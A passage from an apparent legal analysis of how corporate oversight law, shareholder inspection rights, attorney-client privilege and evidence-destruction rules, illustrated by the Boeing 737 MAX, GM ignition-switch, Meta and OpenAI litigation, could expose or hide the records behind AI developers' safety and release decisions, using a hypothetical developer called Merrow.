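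The Supreme Court wrote that accepting contrived reasons "would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", meaning the requirement that agencies explain their decisions. Private companies have no such general duty, so the comparison is limited, but a developer that promises to let test results determine its releases has voluntarily taken on something similar.

A reviewer who finds a post hoc argument can sensibly take the two courts' remedies as a guide. The Supreme Court sent Ross's decision back for a proper explanation, and Strine ordered Netsmart to tell its shareholders more. Neither treated the bad record as proof that the decision was wrong. A reviewer at Merrow could ask for every test run, repeat the one the argument depends on, and have someone other than the chair judge whether the prompts contained hints. If the argument holds up, the company can rely on it from then on, regardless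 of when the chair first thought of it.

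## What board records showed in the Boeing 737 MAX lawsuit

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. Two pension funds led a lawsuit against Boeing's directors, relying heavily on the board's papers, which contained much about production but very little about whether the aircraft was safe.

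The Boeing 737 MAX lawsuit was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholders brought a Caremark claim, which accuses directors of failing in bad faith to oversee one of the company's central risks.

### What a Caremark claim requires

The Caremark claim is named after a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health care company accused of illegal payments to doctors. The judge was only approving a settlement, so his remarks on oversight weren't binding, according to *Stone v. Ritter* in the online casebook H2O. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

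Delaware's Supreme Court adopted his reasoning ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after staff failed to report suspicious transactions. According to Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting or control, or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it.

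On either route, Compliance Week reported, shareholders must show that the directors knew they weren't doing their duty. Carelessness isn't enough. The distinction matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. The AmSouth shareholders lost. The bank had a reporting system, and according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, the violations came from an employee who didn't follow it.

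For years the first route looked almost impossible, since nearly every large company has some kind of reporting system. It became more realistic in 2019 with a case about Blue Bell, which made only ice cream and whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell had food safety manuals and government inspections, but the minutes contained no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), who had become chief justice since his Netsmart opinion, wrote for the full Supreme Court and let the case proceed.

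The directors had argued that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that almost any board could say that. Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to create a system for hearing about it themselves. According to JD Supra, a court may infer a breach when regular board reports contain nothing on an issue this important, particularly one that affects public safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) noted that an oversight claim was still very hard to win.

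### How the shareholders got Boeing's papers

In a lawsuit, each side normally gets the other's documents only after a judge has allowed the case to go ahead. But a shareholder's Caremark complaint must include specific facts about what the directors knew, and those facts are mostly in the company's documents.

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Under the version then in force, they had to show a credible basis for their suspicion, a much lower standard than proof. Boeing's shareholders could meet it fairly easily after two crashes and the grounding of the fleet.

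Shareholders got about 44,100 Boeing documents through section 220, which K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) described as a means of getting evidence before filing a complaint. One shareholder, Local 79, went to court for the records, and the pension funds' lawyers received the documents it obtained. The pension funds' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, later said in court that 440,000 documents had been produced, which was probably a slip of the tongue.

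When a company produces many documents, gaps in them also become more informative. Delaware judges reason that a company answering such a demand has a strong motive to hand over documents that help its directors. If shareholders ask for records of the board's safety work and receive almost none, a judge may infer that the board did very little of it.

### What the papers contained and lacked

On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on whether the case could continue. In her opinion, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), she compared Boeing's records with the gaps Strine found at Blue Bell.

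Before the first crash, Boeing's board regularly considered how fast the company could build the 737 MAX, what it would cost and how it would compete with Airbus. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The Audit Committee oversaw risk in general but focused on financial risk. The board had no schedule for discussing safety and did not require managers to report on it. Managers occasionally mentioned safety, usually to report good news. Staff had raised safety concerns with management, but these never reached the directors.

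The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took about a week to write to the directors about the Lion Air crash of 29 October 2018, and he assured them that the aircraft was safe. The board first discussed the crash on 23 November, on an optional call. In February 2019 it considered an internal investigation and decided to delay it at least until the regulators had finished theirs.

Safety became a regular item on the board's agenda only after the Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March. The directors set up a temporary committee on aircraft design and development in April and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee later that year.

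Zurn let the shareholders continue on both routes. On the first, she found they had adequately alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety. On the second, she treated the Lion Air crash as a warning that the directors had allegedly ignored by accepting Muilenburg's assurances and postponing an investigation. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a claim about the terms on which the board let Muilenburg leave.

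At this stage, a judge takes the shareholders' allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in their favor. Zurn had heard no witnesses and was deciding whether the shareholders' account was believable enough to test.

### From missing discussion to bad faith

If board minutes don't mention a subject, that is reasonable evidence that the board neglected it, but much weaker evidence that the directors knew they were neglecting it, which the law requires for liability. The directors may have believed that engineers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, were handling safety adequately.

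Zurn found some of the missing evidence in public statements by David Calhoun, the lead director, who later became chief executive. After the second crash, he told journalists that the board had met very quickly after Lion Air and had considered grounding the aircraft. The board records contradicted him. Zurn reasoned that because Calhoun described a diligent response that hadn't happened, he probably knew what one would have been.

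Boeing's directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification* that the judge had seen only a partial record. They expected the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, to support them. This was a fair point about quotations taken from press interviews, but any reviewer can still compare public statements with internal records. A developer that publicly describes a careful debate over a release should have records of that debate. If it has none, its public account deserves more suspicion than a thin file would.

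In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the shareholders' lawyer, Friedlander, said it would have been "very difficult" to prove that better oversight before the Lion Air crash would have kept the defect out of the aircraft. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger. By then the directors had a specific warning and could have pushed for Boeing to ground the aircraft.

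He also listed what he couldn't learn from the documents. Managers might have briefed directors orally. The company had blacked out passages about legal advice, which it claimed the right to withhold. He didn't know why Boeing had chosen not to investigate, or how directors would explain that choice under oath. Any of this missing information could have helped or hurt the directors.

A board's silence about a risk may not be enough to sustain a shareholder lawsuit, as the SolarWinds case shows. In 2020 the software company disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its updates. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed their case in 2022. SolarWinds had made two board committees responsible for cybersecurity, and he thought that poor reporting from a committee to the board was not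 an utter failure to have a reporting system. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety.

### The settlement

Boeing and the pension funds negotiated a settlement within weeks of Zurn's ruling and filed it on 5 November 2021. She approved it in February 2022, and Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation* dates the final judgment to 22 March.

Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million on the directors' behalf, under a settlement term quoted in The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). This was by far the largest Caremark settlement in Delaware, but it covered only about one per cent of the more than $20 billion Boeing had lost. The available insurance was $550 million, so the shareholders couldn't have recovered most of the loss.

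No director paid anything personally or admitted fault. Two of the more than 96,000 shareholders who received notice by mail objected. One wanted the directors to contribute, and his lawyer said Muilenburg had left with $62 million. Zurn called the wish for contrition understandable but answered that "the directors have not been held liable". She also noted that a trial might have found them liable but couldn't have produced the reforms Boeing accepted in the settlement.

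Many of those reforms concern what the board hears and who tells it:

- An ombudsperson takes concerns from staff in confidence, for example from those who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. This programme had to last five years.
- The chief aerospace safety officer reports to the full board at least twice a year.
- The safety committee receives information about staff complaints, the FAA's orders on unsafe aircraft and other significant dealings with the FAA. Only independent directors can sit on it.
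- At least three directors must have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.
- Different people must serve as chief executive and chair of the board.
- Boeing must publish its safety improvements.

Apart from the ombudsperson programme, these commitments were binding for at least four years, a period that ended in spring 2026 if counted from the final judgment. They produce regular reports, so a future judge or reviewer could see whether the board had received bad news and what it did next. They don't guarantee safe aircraft. In January 2024, while they were in force, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

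### Less for shareholders to inspect after 2025

Today's shareholders would probably get far less from Boeing. In March 2025 Delaware's legislators rewrote section 220 and defined the "books and records" that shareholders can inspect. The list includes the company's charter and bylaws, the minutes of the board and its committees, records of their actions, and materials that directors received "in connection with" actions they took. It also includes a few other formal documents, such as recent financial statements, but not ordinary emails.

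The shareholder must also describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. A court can also order the company to produce other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential.

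| Record | Example | Can a shareholder inspect it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Board and board committee minutes | Boeing's February 2019 decision to delay an investigation | Yes |
| Papers given to directors for a decision they took | A safety report attached to a board vote | Yes |
| Papers for a briefing that led to no action | A routine update on test results | Doubtful |
| Messages between directors and the chief executive | Muilenburg's assurances after Lion Air | Usually only with a court order |
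| Minutes of a staff committee | Merrow's safety committee, 9 March | Usually only with a court order |
| Drafts, test logs and staff objections | The Merrow test lead's page, if it never went to the board | Usually only with a court order |

There were good reasons to limit inspections, since a company could spend heavily on searching its emails before anyone had shown any wrongdoing, and many demands produced no result. The Delaware Supreme Court had already moved toward limiting them in a 2019 case against the software company Palantir, when it indicated that companies that properly document their decisions can usually satisfy shareholders with formal papers alone.

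The new law makes minutes much more important and gives companies more reason to mention safety in them. A secretary can easily add the sentence "the board discussed safety risks." Under the old rules, shareholders could compare a sentence like that with the slides, the agenda and the directors' emails, but now they may have little besides the minutes.

Gaps in board records have also become harder to interpret. Judges inferred a lot from the gaps in Boeing's records because shareholders had received so many documents. If a company hands over only minutes and formal board papers, its directors can argue that they discussed the matter in messages the law no longer requires the company to produce. That argument is weaker for something as important as a fatal crash, which a conscientious board would normally discuss at a formal meeting.

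The limits apply only to inspection. Shareholders can still ask for emails in the lawsuit itself if their complaint gets past the first stage, but it is difficult to write a specific enough complaint without those emails.

### Whether the doctrine reaches AI developers

Several leading AI developers are Delaware companies. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. These directors still owe the usual duties, including the duty of oversight.

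This arrangement gives the public no right to sue. Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance, and they generally need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, a stake worth $2 million if that is less. Caremark claims also belong to shareholders, but have no minimum shareholding. A person harmed by a model would need some other kind of claim.

The argument that Caremark applies is fairly strong for companies whose main business is AI. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, placed the ruling in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" involving product safety, and a serious accident with an AI model could be another such trauma. Anthropic and OpenAI describe safety as central to their purpose. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025 that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders'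 profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. After an accident, a director would therefore find it hard to argue that safety was a side issue.

There are also good reasons to doubt that such a claim would succeed. Caremark cases have usually involved companies that broke the law, and in the SolarWinds case Glasscock was reluctant to extend the doctrine to ordinary business risk. A developer can release a dangerous model without breaking any rule. This objection is a little weaker now that California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If one of them released a model without the safeguards its framework required, shareholders could argue that it had broken the law as well as its promise.

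Another difficulty is that shareholders can recover only the company's own losses. The crashes cost Boeing money through grounded aircraft, fines and compensation. If a model helped someone carry out an attack and the developer paid nothing, shareholders would have little to recover, even if the attack did great harm to others.

AI developers have also built the oversight structures that Boeing lacked. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to its board. A plaintiff could hardly claim that these boards utterly failed to set up an oversight system, and would instead need to show that they ignored warnings.

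The Clovis Oncology case, also from 2019, suggests what this might look like. Clovis was testing a lung cancer drug under rules that counted a patient's improvement only if a later scan confirmed it. The company reported a better success rate by including unconfirmed improvements. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the shareholders' suit proceed because the directors had allegedly received reports showing this and done nothing. The closest equivalent at an AI developer would be a board that received both of Merrow's scores, saw that the published safety report included only the lower one, and didn't ask why. If the board received only the final report, its papers would contain no such warning.

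Shareholders might sue the executives instead. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. That duty fits AI developers well because executives usually make the release decision. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group isn't a board committee, so its minutes aren't among the records shareholders can normally inspect.

Private companies also have far fewer shareholders than Boeing, and start-ups often ask employees to give up their inspection rights in exchange for shares. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and a nonprofit has no shareholders. An investor in the operating company might therefore have no right to the committee's minutes unless the company's own board had received them.

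The law also gives developers a reason to avoid board votes. If Anthropic's directors vote on a Risk Report, the staff criticism that comes with it becomes material connected with a board action, and shareholders can probably inspect it. If the directors only read the report, the company can argue that they took no action and that shareholders therefore can't inspect the criticism. A lawyer trying to limit the company's exposure might advise the board to accept briefings instead of voting, even though a vote would give the directors more control over the release.

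## Legal privilege, court discovery and destroyed records

A board wouldn't normally have to disclose such advice, because attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The privilege matters most in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery covers the emails, chats and drafts that Delaware shareholders can no longer easily inspect, so it is the strongest tool most outsiders have for finding out how a developer decided on a release. But a company can't hand over records it deleted or discussions nobody wrote down.

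### What privilege covers

In 1976 the drug company Upjohn learned that a subsidiary had made payments to foreign officials. Its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed staff, and the tax authorities then demanded the answers. A lower court limited privilege to the senior people who could act on a lawyer's advice. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that limit in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), because junior employees can also "embroil the corporation in serious legal difficulties" and often have the information its lawyers need.

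Privilege covers what employees told the lawyers but not the underlying facts. The government could still ask an Upjohn manager whether he had paid an official, though not what he had written to the general counsel about it. If Merrow's test lead emailed the company's lawyer to ask whether Merrow had to report the second test run, Merrow could withhold her email but would still have to hand over the score of 67 and the test log.

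Work-product protection covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent who badly needs the facts in it can sometimes get them, but the lawyers' thinking has much stronger protection. In Upjohn's case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government hadn't shown enough need to see the lawyers' interview notes. A safety report that a developer writes for every release shouldn't qualify, even if its staff worry about lawsuits, because the company would have written it anyway.

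### Mixed legal and safety advice

A release committee may discuss in one meeting whether a model is dangerous and whether releasing it would break California law. Many federal courts treat a communication as privileged only if legal advice was its primary purpose. In a 2014 case about the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a looser test, under which legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes. It held that the company's internal investigation was privileged even though defence regulations required it. The Supreme Court agreed to settle the question in a later case but dismissed that case in January 2023 without deciding it. A developer's compliance review might therefore be privileged in one court and open to discovery in another.

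Judges look beyond a record's legal label when deciding whether it is privileged. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a copyright case brought by authors in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson reviewed a Meta compliance document entry by entry. He let Meta withhold what four lawyers had written, but ordered it to release another employee's comments and change of the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", because that employee was only carrying out a business policy. A week later, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over most of a disputed set of Slack messages and emails after finding that they weren't legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025).

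Suppose Merrow's general counsel had sat in on the committee's meeting and received a copy of every document. Most of the file would still be open to discovery:

| Merrow document | Probably privileged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from both test runs | No | They are facts. |
| Head of product's comment on the safety report | No | It asks for different wording, without seeking legal advice. |
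| General counsel's comments on the same draft | Mostly yes | They are legal advice, if they concern legal risk. |
| Minutes of 9 March | Mostly no | Merrow could black out any passage that records legal advice. |
| Test lead's objection, copied to the general counsel | No | She was asking the committee to reconsider. |
| Test lead's email asking whether the release is lawful | Yes | It is a request for legal advice. |

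The company itself first decides which documents are privileged and lists those it withholds in a privilege log, which gives opponents only a short description of each. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, reported a complaint that Meta had removed more than 73,841 documents from its logs and released them months after fact-finding had closed. The figure comes from Meta's opponents, and a company with millions of documents will make mistakes. But an excessive privilege claim can keep a document hidden for a while even if a judge would reject it, and a safety reviewer with three weeks cannot ask a judge to rule on the claim.

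### Meta's research on teenagers

Privilege doesn't apply when a client uses a lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud. A judge can read the disputed papers in private before deciding whether this exception applies. Chhabria (2025) explained in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that, to get this review, the other side needs only enough facts for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the papers may support its claim that the exception applies.

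The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to teenage users. Meta handed over four documents from 2022 and 2023 and then demanded them back as privileged. In them, company researchers described lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators might use them. The lawyers had also tried to block or redesign a study of mental health harms. Related lawsuits against Meta had already begun.

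On 23 October 2025, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta had to produce the documents. She found probable cause that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice in order to "obfuscate its potential liability", which she treated as misconduct within the crime-fraud exception. She stressed that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

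*Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reported in January that Williams had refused to reconsider. Within days, two California judges examined the same four documents and disagreed with her. The federal ruling depended on whether the original versions had survived, as *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes in detail. Meta had already produced seven versions of one study and confirmed that it still had versions of the other material from before the lawyers' advice. Some of the suggested changes had never been made. The judge let Meta keep the lawyers' advice secret but ordered it to hand over the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could compare the texts themselves. He left open reconsidering the ruling if those versions turned out not to exist.

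The California state judge similarly wrote that a lawyer may advise in confidence on the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, so long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in a lawsuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote the passage in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026).

In July the District's highest court left Williams's orders in place. It would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), so it didn't have to decide which approach was better. It may never have to, because in August Meta agreed to a settlement of about $17 billion that includes the District, though the settlement still needed a judge's approval, according to Common Dreams' *$17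 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'*.

The federal solution in California would work fairly well for a safety reviewer. Anyone with Merrow's drafts of 4 and 6 March can see that "cannot rule out" became "does not reach" without knowing what a lawyer said in between. But if a lawyer persuades staff not to run a test, or to drop the awkward question from it before anyone writes it down, there is no earlier version to compare, and the only trace may be in the privileged messages.

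Williams also rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege in 2021, when a senior executive denied that the company commissions research and then brushes it under the carpet. She reasoned that the executive hadn't disclosed any legal advice. A developer can therefore praise its own safety process in public and still withhold its lawyers' part in it.

### Deleted chats and the duty to keep evidence

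A company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Before then, it can delete drafts and messages on any schedule it likes, unless another law requires it to keep them. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that someone had a duty to keep.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a judge can do about lost electronic records. The judge first asks whether the company should have kept the information, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the information can be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. Severe penalties require a finding that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and carelessness is not enough even if the lost material was important. If the judge finds intent, the judge may presume that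 the lost material was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the whole case against the company.

Google set its employees' one-to-one chats to disappear after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. When the game maker Epic and others sued over its app store, Google told the relevant staff to preserve evidence but left each of them to decide which chats to save. In surviving chats, employees reminded one another that a conversation with history on could end up in court. Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. That December he told the jury it could infer that the deleted messages were unfavourable to Google, and the jury found against the company.

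Two other judges criticized Google but imposed no penalty. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths" to which the company went to avoid a paper trail. He didn't need to sanction Google because he had already found against it on the surviving evidence. Leonie Brinkema did the same in 2025 in a case about online advertising. Donato's instruction probably hurt Google, but Epic also had plenty of other evidence, so it is hard to say how much the missing chats damaged Google's case.

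Preserving everything can also reduce people's privacy. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers suing the company thought some might contain their articles. OpenAI had to do this until late September, including for conversations from millions of people who had nothing to do with the case.

Safety reviewers can't rely on these rules to preserve records. If nobody is likely to sue over Merrow 4, Merrow may delete its drafts and chats a month after the launch. California has subpoenaed and sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI must now keep the relevant records, but not necessarily those of an uneventful release in the same month.

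### General Motors' missing minutes and forbidden words

Employees who expect a lawsuit may also stop writing things down. In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Engineers had known about the defect for about a decade. A compensation fund later linked it to 124 deaths.

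GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. In his 2014 report, he described a problem that had passed through a long series of committees, and few meeting minutes showed who had decided what. He concluded that "no single person owned any decision". Some employees told him they had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, though he didn't establish that a lawyer had ever given that instruction.

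GM had also trained staff to avoid certain words. A 2008 presentation, which became public when GM agreed to pay a $35 million penalty to the road safety regulator, listed dozens of them. Some of the advice was reasonable, since calling a car a "rolling sarcophagus" doesn't identify the part that failed. But the list also included "safety" and "defect", and staff were supposed to write instead that a part "does not perform to design". American law requires a recall when a car has a safety defect, so GM was teaching its engineers to avoid the word that would have obliged it to act. Valukas found that a bulletin to dealers about the switch left out the word "stall" because it might have attracted attention. A dealer trying to work out why a customer's car had stalled could easily have missed the bulletin.

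An AI developer could do the same with "reached the threshold". If its lawyers discouraged staff from using the phrase in messages, a reviewer might search the record for it, find nothing, and conclude that nobody thought the threshold had been reached.

The privileged part of GM's record wasn't much use to GM either. Outside lawyers defending the company in lawsuits over the crashes warned its legal department in writing that juries might award punitive damages. They were free to be frank, but the in-house lawyers who received the warnings settled cases and didn't take the problem to the general counsel, Michael Millikin, until 2014.

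### Why showing a reviewer the papers is risky

Privilege depends on confidentiality, so a company that shows a privileged memo to an outsider usually waives the privilege and can no longer withhold the memo from everyone else. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave its lawyers' bills and the minutes of its governing bodies to a government agency that audited its defence contracts. The tax authorities then asked for the same papers. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that MIT could no longer claim privilege over what it had shown the auditors.

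Companies have asked courts to recognise selective waiver, which would let them show privileged papers to a regulator and still withhold them from opponents in private lawsuits. One federal appeals court accepted the idea in 1978, and nearly every other appeals court to consider it since has rejected it. In 2006 another court ordered the telephone company Qwest to give shareholders who were suing it about 220,000 pages of privileged material that it had already given to federal investigators under confidentiality agreements.

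The judges reason that privilege exists so that clients will talk openly to their lawyers, and that a client willing to show the result to a third party doesn't need that protection. They also think it unfair for a company to choose which of its opponents may read a document. The counterargument is that companies will cooperate less with investigators if everyone else who might sue can then use what they hand over. That is surely true to some extent, although Qwest cooperated despite the risk.

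Developers can partly avoid this problem. Work-product protection is harder to lose than privilege, because a company usually loses it only by showing the papers to an opponent or to someone likely to pass them to one. In 2010 an appeals court found that Dow Chemical hadn't lost this protection for papers it had shown to its auditor, Deloitte. A company can also sometimes publish a conclusion without having to disclose the notes behind it. GM published Valukas's report, and a judge ruled in 2015 that it could still withhold his team's interview records. He relied partly on a federal rule that limits waiver when a company discloses something to a federal agency, but a developer dealing with a private evaluator can't count on that rule. A federal judge can also order that sharing papers won't waive privilege, but only in a pending lawsuit.

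A developer's lawyers could hire the evaluator themselves. Courts have extended privilege to accountants and other experts who help a lawyer give legal advice. Hiring the evaluator this way would protect its papers, but the evaluator would be working for the developer's legal team, so its findings should not count as an independent review.

In 2006, Congress provided that when a bank gives information to its supervisor, this "shall not be construed as waiving, destroying, or otherwise affecting any privilege" the bank could claim against anyone else (12 U.S.C. 1828(x)). If an examiner reads a bank's privileged legal memo on a doubtful loan programme, the bank can still withhold the memo from a customer who sues over the programme.

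An equivalent of the banking law for AI reviewers would need to be federal, because federal courts apply federal privilege rules, not state ones, to federal claims. It would also have to define a reviewer, because the banking law covers only public authorities and most of those who now examine AI developers are private. If any consultant counted, a developer could show its papers to a friendly one and claim credit for openness, so someone would have to approve reviewers and bind them to confidentiality. The law should cover papers that a reviewer passes on to a regulator and exempt them from freedom of information requests.

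Such a privilege would also need limits. An ordinary test log shouldn't become privileged just because a reviewer has read it. A developer that defends itself in court by citing a reviewer's favourable report should have to produce the papers the reviewer relied on.

People who sue developers would lose very little evidence under a similar provision for AI, because a well-advised developer already withholds its privileged papers from outside reviewers, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access. A larger gap is that the banking provision only makes sharing safe. Bank examiners have a separate power to demand records, and without a similar power an AI reviewer would still depend on the developer's consent.

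### What lawsuits have brought out of AI developers

Lawsuits have already made public more of AI developers' internal debate than any voluntary arrangement, though little of it is about safety decisions.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its promise to remain a nonprofit. The case made public years of emails among the founders. In October 2025 the former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified that he had written the board's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising the chief executive, Sam Altman, before they dismissed Altman in 2023. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but a copy survived, and Musk's lawyers questioned him about it. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never reached the main allegations, and Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon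 Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

The copyright cases have come closer to showing a chain of approval. According to a Meta memo in *Kadrey*, the company's AI team was approved to train on LibGen, a website of pirated books, after escalating the question to "MZ", presumably the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. An engineer had written that downloading such files on a company laptop didn't feel right. The documents include an objection, an escalation and an approval, which is more than any system card gives about a safety decision. Meta still won most of the case in June 2025 because the judge thought the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of harm to the market for their books.

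In a similar case against Anthropic, the judge quoted chief executive Dario Amodei on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog" over licensing books. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

The dispute over OpenAI's deleted books shows how legal privilege can hide the reasons for a decision. An OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018, and the company used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted the two datasets containing them in mid-2022, before anyone had sued. In 2024 its lawyers said it had deleted them "due to their non-use". When the authors suing it asked for details, OpenAI withdrew that explanation, and in July 2025 it told them that it didn't believe there were any reasons it could disclose without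 revealing legal advice.

In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege by giving "non-use" as a reason and then changing its position. She also thought it had put its good faith at issue by denying that it had knowingly broken the law. In February 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein set her ruling aside (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). He reasoned that "non-use" disclosed no legal advice, and that a company can deny an accusation without relying on what its lawyers told it. He called some of OpenAI's wording "inartful" and considered it improper that a witness had been told not to answer a factual question.

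In return, OpenAI told the court that it wouldn't argue at trial that it had believed its conduct was lawful. If it did, the authors could demand the legal advice. The same rule would apply to a developer sued over a dangerous release. It could refuse to disclose its lawyers' advice or tell the jury that it went ahead in good faith because its lawyers had approved, but not both.

OpenAI later recovered versions of the datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. The authors also allege that OpenAI called the files Libgen1 and Libgen2 internally but published the blander names Books1 and Books2, according to Phonandroid's *OpenAI aurait renommé ses fichiers de livres piratés pour effacer leurs traces*, a French news report. No court has ruled on that allegation. Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The briefing finished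 in November 2026 and he had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), published by the Authors Guild, one of the organisations suing.

Keeping the files might not have been safer for OpenAI. Another judge had criticised Anthropic for storing pirated books permanently, while Wang thought that deleting such books could be evidence against OpenAI. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, concluded that a company could be faulted for either choice.

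These cases exposed records about books and corporate control because the plaintiffs sued over those issues. The attorney general's suit over the Hugging Face attack may be the first to reach the minutes and messages behind safety decisions, if it gets as far as discovery.

### Whether safety debate should go through lawyers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups that supported Meta in the District's case, make a good argument for involving lawyers early. Employees often make claims that go beyond what they know. One person's guess can read like the company's conclusion, and a note such as "this is negligence" may come from someone who doesn't know the word's legal meaning. A lawyer who asks the author to mark an opinion as an opinion makes the record more accurate. The groups also point out that nearly all legal advice makes a company harder to sue, so a judge who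 treats that as misconduct could remove privilege from ordinary legal work.

AI developers have real legal questions, because California's SB 53 requires them to follow their published safety frameworks and a wrong statement about a threshold could mislead investors and regulators. Privilege may also encourage people to report bad news that they wouldn't put in an ordinary email. Lawyers sometimes restrain their clients, too. Even Williams, before ruling against Meta, quoted an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling would-be clients that they are "damned fools and should stop".

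The case against privilege rests mainly on what companies have done. Google told staff to copy lawyers into any written discussion of certain revenue-sharing deals, and the Justice Department complained that the lawyers often never replied. Meta's researchers understood their lawyers to be asking for less evidence of what the company knew. GM's lawyers had the clearest warnings, and the company kept selling and servicing the cars. Each company could say it was only seeking legal advice, and outsiders learned otherwise only because of lawsuits.

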